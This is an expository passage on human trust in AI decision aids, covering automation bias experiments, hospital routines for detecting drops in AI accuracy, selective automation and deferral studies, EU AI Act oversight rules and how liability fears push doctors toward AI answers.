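Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether announcing a change helps. Seventy people recruited at a university looked for naval mines in sonar images with an aid that was right 83% of the time. Partway through, the researchers changed the aid's balance of errors but not its overall accuracy. Half of the participants knew the false-alarm rate for each setting.

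| Setting | False alarms per 100 images | Missed mines per 100 images | Alarms that were right | All-clears that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer alarms | 6 | 11 | 87% | 80% |
| More alarms | 12 | 5 | 79% | 88% |

The informed group trusted the aid more and was about equally ready to report a mine at both settings, whereas the uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid raised more alarms. But informed people were no better at telling mines from other objects. Accuracy averaged 81% and 82% at the two settings, while people working without the aid after some practice reached 84%.

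The announcement gave the false-alarm rate and said that the aid might detect more or fewer mines, but it didn't explain how to respond. A useful notice would have told people that, with more alarms, they should trust each alarm a little less and each all-clear a little more. Feedback on trust itself may not help either. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that such feedback did not make people more accurate in using an aid.

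### A routine for keeping trust current

For each case, a hospital should log the software version, the AI's output and confidence, the doctor's own first reading if she made one, her final decision and the eventual diagnosis. It should also note the scanner, the kind of patient and any known failure pattern, such as blur. Without the version number, the hospital cannot connect a rise in errors with an update.

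The number of cases needed to detect a decline follows from a standard formula. Let $p_0$ be the old accuracy and $p_1$ the new one. To limit false alarms to about 5% and detect a real fall about 80% of the time, the hospital needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

For a fall from 95% to 90%, this is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.218 + 0.84 \times 0.3}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 150$$

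In 150 cases, the hospital should expect 7 or 8 errors at the old accuracy and 15 at the new. If it investigates whenever it counts 12 or more, it will catch the fall 83% of the time and raise a false alarm in 7% of batches. These rates don't match the targets exactly because the formula is approximate and the error threshold must be a whole number. Detecting a smaller fall, from 95% to 93%, takes about 820 cases.

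A doctor who reads 20 scans a shift would need more than seven shifts to read 150, so staff have to pool their results. A decline that affects only children's scans takes about 150 children's scans to detect, and may hardly show in the overall figures.

| Event | What the hospital should check | What staff need to hear |
|---|---|---|
| One striking error | The recent error count, and whether the case fits a pattern | Whether the error rate has changed, and any new pattern |
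| Software update | Both versions on the same stored cases | Which cases they can no longer accept unchecked, and which they now can |
| New scanner or kind of patient | The AI's results on local cases of that kind | That the AI is untested on these cases until results arrive |
| Error count reaches the alarm level | Where the extra errors fall | What to check in the meantime |
| A long time without a visible error | Whether staff still catch planted errors | How many they missed, and of what kind |

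Staff can practise on old scans with known diagnoses, some with wrong AI readings. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, planted errors in the AI's advice on three of six written cases. That suits an experiment, but regular practice with so many errors could teach staff to distrust a good AI. A set of 20 scans with four planted errors, each of a kind the current version makes, would be enough for a short session. The instructor should say afterwards that real errors are much rarer. Staff could also explain what is wrong with each reading they reject, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would appear to catch every error.

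### When outcomes arrive late or never

This routine depends on finding out when the AI was wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the right answer after each conversation with a chatbot followed a consistently right one 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, a good record gave the chatbot no advantage. People relied heavily on the chatbots at first and relied on them less only after seeing evidence of errors, so people who never learn the outcomes will probably keep trusting the AI as much as they did at first.

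Hospitals mostly lack outcomes for patients the AI marked as clear. A patient with a missed bleed may go home and later turn up at another hospital. The first hospital can find some of these errors by having a specialist reread a random sample of scans, including ones on which the doctor and the AI agreed. If the department reads 100 scans a day and the specialist rereads five, collecting 150 results takes 30 days, so a fall to 90% could easily go unnoticed for a month.

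Running the AI on a fixed set of old scans can reveal the effects of an update the same day. But it can't detect drift, because the old scans don't reflect later changes in the hospital's patients. To detect drift early, the hospital can watch for signs that don't depend on a diagnosis, such as an increase in scans that the AI marks as unfamiliar, or in disagreements between the AI and doctors who read the scan first. These signs show that something has changed, but not whether the AI has become less accurate.

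For some decisions, nobody may ever learn the right answer. After an air strike, an analyst may never find out whether the people in a vehicle were fighters, so an AI that misidentified them can keep its good record.

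## Choosing another safeguard when trust cannot be calibrated in time

An analyst who never learns outcomes can't find out when to trust an AI, and neither can a doctor who can't read the scan in two minutes. Telling them to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, won't help much if their problem is discrimination loss, which means following the AI in the wrong cases. The organisation then has to use another safeguard, which can be letting the AI decide, keeping the AI away from the case, bringing in another person, or waiting.

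### Whether adding a person helps

Choosing well requires knowing how people perform alone, how the AI performs alone, and how they perform together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that reported all three. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

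The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (by 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (by 0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give examples of both from a single research team. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to follow an AI, but they did not test this. If they are right, a junior doctor who reads scans badly has the most to gain from the AI's advice but is also the least able to judge when to overrule it.

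*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction, which made the problem seem to be fading. But the same team's newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and finds a shortfall of 0.35 when people working with AI are compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. That figure comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

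These averages cover very different tasks, so a hospital can't use them to predict what its own staff would do. The comparison is also demanding, because researchers learn which of the two was better after the experiment. A hospital has to know beforehand, which means testing both on its own cases.

Dividing a task between people and AI may work better than having them share every decision. In *AutoAnalysis*, human-AI combinations performed better relative to the stronger of the two working alone when each handled different parts of the task. But this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the experiments also differed in other ways.

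### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

The simplest division is by case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out where to draw the line, using an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. Let $x$ be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and suppose the AI is well calibrated. Accepting its more likely answer is then right with probability $\max\{x, 1-x\}$. Let $V(x)$ be the share of such cases that people get right when they see the AI's figure. The AI should decide alone when

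$$\max\{x,\,1-x\} > V(x)$$

Suppose the AI gives 95%, and people who see that figure are right 88% of the time. They are overruling it too often, so the AI should decide. If it gives 60% and people are right 70% of the time, a person should decide. (These figures are invented.)

In the experiment, people who saw a confident AI prediction were less accurate than the prediction, mainly because they were too sure of their own information. The best policy therefore let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's predictions. When Agarwal and colleagues tested five policies, each performed within 1.6 percentage points of their forecast. Showing people the AI's predictions on the uncertain cases added almost nothing, so nearly all of the AI's value came from the cases it decided alone.

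An earlier paper by Agarwal and co-authors reached a similar conclusion about radiologists. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the best system would give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. One reason was that the radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. If a doctor and an AI both see a shadow on the same blurred image, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that when people neglect this overlap, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone. If people combined the information perfectly, they would always add something. Automation can therefore be the better choice even when people know things the AI doesn't, because of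 how they use its advice.

The best way to divide decisions between AI and people also changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment with GPT-4o, then estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. In that estimate, the best policy still sent a substantial share of statements to people, but it was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

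*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tried a cruder rule on visual reasoning puzzles. Each of 100 students solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of those it advised on. Recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one, ranged from 16.2% among people who saw written explanations to 37.5% among those who saw the AI's probability for each option. With only 20 people in each group, these differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

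The researchers then used the answers from the group that saw probabilities to calculate what would have happened under selective automation. This method would use the AI's answer if the AI's first choice led its second by more than ten percentage points, and the person's answer otherwise.

| | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide every puzzle | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
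| Selective automation | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |

All of the gain came from correct AI answers that people had rejected, while slightly more of the AI's errors got through. Selective automation can therefore raise average accuracy without protecting anyone from the AI's confident errors. Nobody worked under the policy, so people might have behaved differently if they had known that the AI was deciding some puzzles.

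On law-school questions, the same rule could have done badly because the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Written explanations worked best there. People who saw them corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors and were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone. The two tasks used different models and explanations, so the study can't show why the results differed, and an organisation would have to test each task separately.

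A hospital that automates some readings also has to consider how much harm each kind of error would do. It could have the AI call the radiologist automatically whenever it flags a bleed, but never send a patient home on the AI's all-clear alone. It also needs audits, because doctors no longer look at the automated cases. Even if a specialist rereads 300 of them and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

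### When the AI hands a case back

Sending uncertain cases to people assumes that they will handle those cases as well as they did before the AI arrived. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. An AI scored the likelihood of each cause. Some clinicians saw every score, including the wrong ones. Others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong scores and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions whose scores were chosen for withholding.

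| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean the AI had found nothing, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The causes that still had scores may also have come to mind more easily. Part of the effect could be fatigue, since the cases without AI always came first.

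The rise in missed treatments was about 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test that difference statistically, but it suggests that the doctor on her first night is particularly at risk of missing a treatment. A message such as "Not checked for pneumonia: examine the patient for it" might work better than a polite deferral, though nobody has tested it in this setting. The experiment also gave deferral an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to identify which scores were wrong, and a real system would miss some of them.

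### Restricting, doubling up, waiting and withholding

The organisation has other options when the AI isn't good enough to decide alone, or when law or policy requires a human decision. Most of the conditions below are inferences.

| Safeguard | When it fits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automate, then audit | The AI alone beats staff, with or without its advice, and someone can catch or reverse an error in time | Confident errors go unseen until the audit |
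| Send uncertain cases to people | The AI's uncertainty picks out its errors, and people do better on those cases | People treat missing advice as an all-clear |
| Restrict the tool to tested conditions | Software can recognise those conditions, such as the scanner or the patient's age | Conditions change in a way the software doesn't check |
| Add a second person | That person can judge independently in the time available | Both people make the same mistake |
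| Delay an irreversible act | Waiting is likely to bring new evidence | The patient gets worse in the meantime |
| Withhold the tool | Staff do better without it, and the AI alone is no better than they are | Staff lose its help on the cases it gets right |

Restricting the tool works best when nobody has to remember the restriction. If nobody has tested an AI scan reader on children, the software can refuse to open children's scans, so the doctor doesn't have to decide whether to trust its reading. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) explored a similar idea for moderating online content, in which people decide in advance where the AI may act.

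A second reviewer helps less if both people see the same AI advice. Suppose a doctor accepts half of the AI's wrong scan readings. If a colleague also accepts half, but errs independently, both will accept only a quarter of them. If the same convincing display misleads both, the share could stay close to half. The colleague should therefore read the scan before seeing the AI's output or the first doctor's opinion.

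Waiting is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it causes. Some strokes come from a clot and others from a bleed, and a drug that dissolves clots can kill a patient who is bleeding. Suppose the AI reports no bleed, and a second reading would take ten minutes. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $r$ the chance that the second reading would reveal it, $H$ the harm of giving the drug to a bleeding patient, and $D$ the harm of ten minutes' delay. The doctor should wait if

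$$p\,r\,H > D$$

If $p$ is 2%, $r$ is 80% and $H$ is 100 times $D$, waiting prevents 1.6 times as much harm as it causes. If $H$ is only 50 times $D$, the ratio falls to 0.8, and the doctor should give the drug at once. The hospital can do this calculation in advance and write the answer into its protocol, since the doctor can't do it at the bedside. The Patriot crew faced the same trade-off when they mistook the Tornado for a missile.

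Withholding the tool can be right even when it helps on average, if the cases it makes worse are the deadly ones. If all errors count equally, withholding it is justified only when misleading predictions are common. Given the gains and losses estimated earlier from Morey and colleagues' intensive-care test, an AI that gave only its best and its most misleading kinds of prediction would do net harm if more than about 36% of its predictions were misleading.

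### Whether trust is the right question

Waiting for more evidence or asking a colleague can be the right choice whatever one thinks of the AI, and Benk and Sokol base their objection to the trust framing on this. They distinguish making a choice from deciding how to make it. People can follow a rule, take small steps, or delegate the choice to someone else, and acting on an AI's recommendation is a form of delegating. With well-calibrated trust, the hiker in the fog can judge whether the AI is trustworthy enough to delegate to, but not whether delegating is better than turning back.

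Benk and Sokol also argue that trust calibration treats goals and options as fixed. A conversation with an AI can change what a person wants, which changes the standard for judging the advice. For open-ended decisions, Benk and Sokol prefer AI that helps people work out their goals and options to AI that gives them an answer to accept or reject.

The hiker must still decide whether to act on the recommendation. An AI that helps with goals and options can also leave out the best option, so its user still needs to know how far to rely on it. Benk and Sokol do not call trust irrelevant, and they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head injury, as judging a decision by its process can require.

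The objection seems right that an organisation should first ask whether anyone should be accepting or rejecting an AI's answer at all, and only then how to help them do it well. The order matters little for a doctor looking for a bleed, who has few options, most of which the hospital can settle in advance. It matters much more for a commander deciding whether to attack, because the attack may be unwise even if the AI identifies every vehicle correctly.

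### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies heavily on the overseer's judgment. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law that came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

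Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the awareness rule will achieve much. It places the duty on the provider, but automation bias also depends on the workplace, which the provider doesn't control. The rule is also hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased requires knowing what an unbiased one would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

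Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Yet participants in the nephrology trial kept more than half of the wrong answers that the AI's advice could have corrected. Warning them about automation bias could have made this worse. Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even there, national or EU law can lift the requirement for police and border authorities.

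### How blame favours the AI's answer

A doctor can judge an AI's advice perfectly and still follow bad advice if she expects more blame for rejecting it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported on mock-jury research that first appeared in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 lay people read about radiologists who were sued after missing a real abnormality. When a radiologist had missed a brain bleed without using AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

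Fear of a lawsuit could push a doctor towards the AI's answer, however good or bad the AI is. Under the threshold rule set out earlier, with a missed bleed nine times as harmful as a false alarm, her threshold for acting on a flag was 10%. If she also fears being sued for wrongly overruling a flag, and this fear weighs as much with her as the harm to the patient, her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9 + 9), or about 5%. She then orders follow-up scans on flags that she has good reason to dismiss. If the AI reports a clear scan, agreeing with it may give her a little protection, so she has less reason to keep looking.

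Information about the AI's error rates does reduce the blame. When participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, the share siding against a radiologist who had agreed with a mistaken all-clear fell from a half to a third. Bettelheim reports that providing error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. A hospital that measures its AI's errors can therefore use the results to defend its staff as well as to train them.

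The radiologist was wrong in every scenario, so the research does not cover doctors who follow a false alarm and harm a patient with unnecessary treatment. The participants also answered alone, without a trial or a jury's discussion, and nobody measured whether doctors change their decisions in response. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, believes doctors have reason to, because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

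Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output may protect the doctor from liability as well as protect the patient. In a 2026 experiment described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had wrongly dismissed an AI's flag. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% if he read it both before and after. In an emergency, a doctor may not have time for two readings.

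In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws could worsen the imbalance if they protected doctors who follow bad advice but not those who reject advice for good reasons and turn out to be wrong. A hospital can offset some of this by stating in writing when staff may overrule the AI and by supporting those who do.
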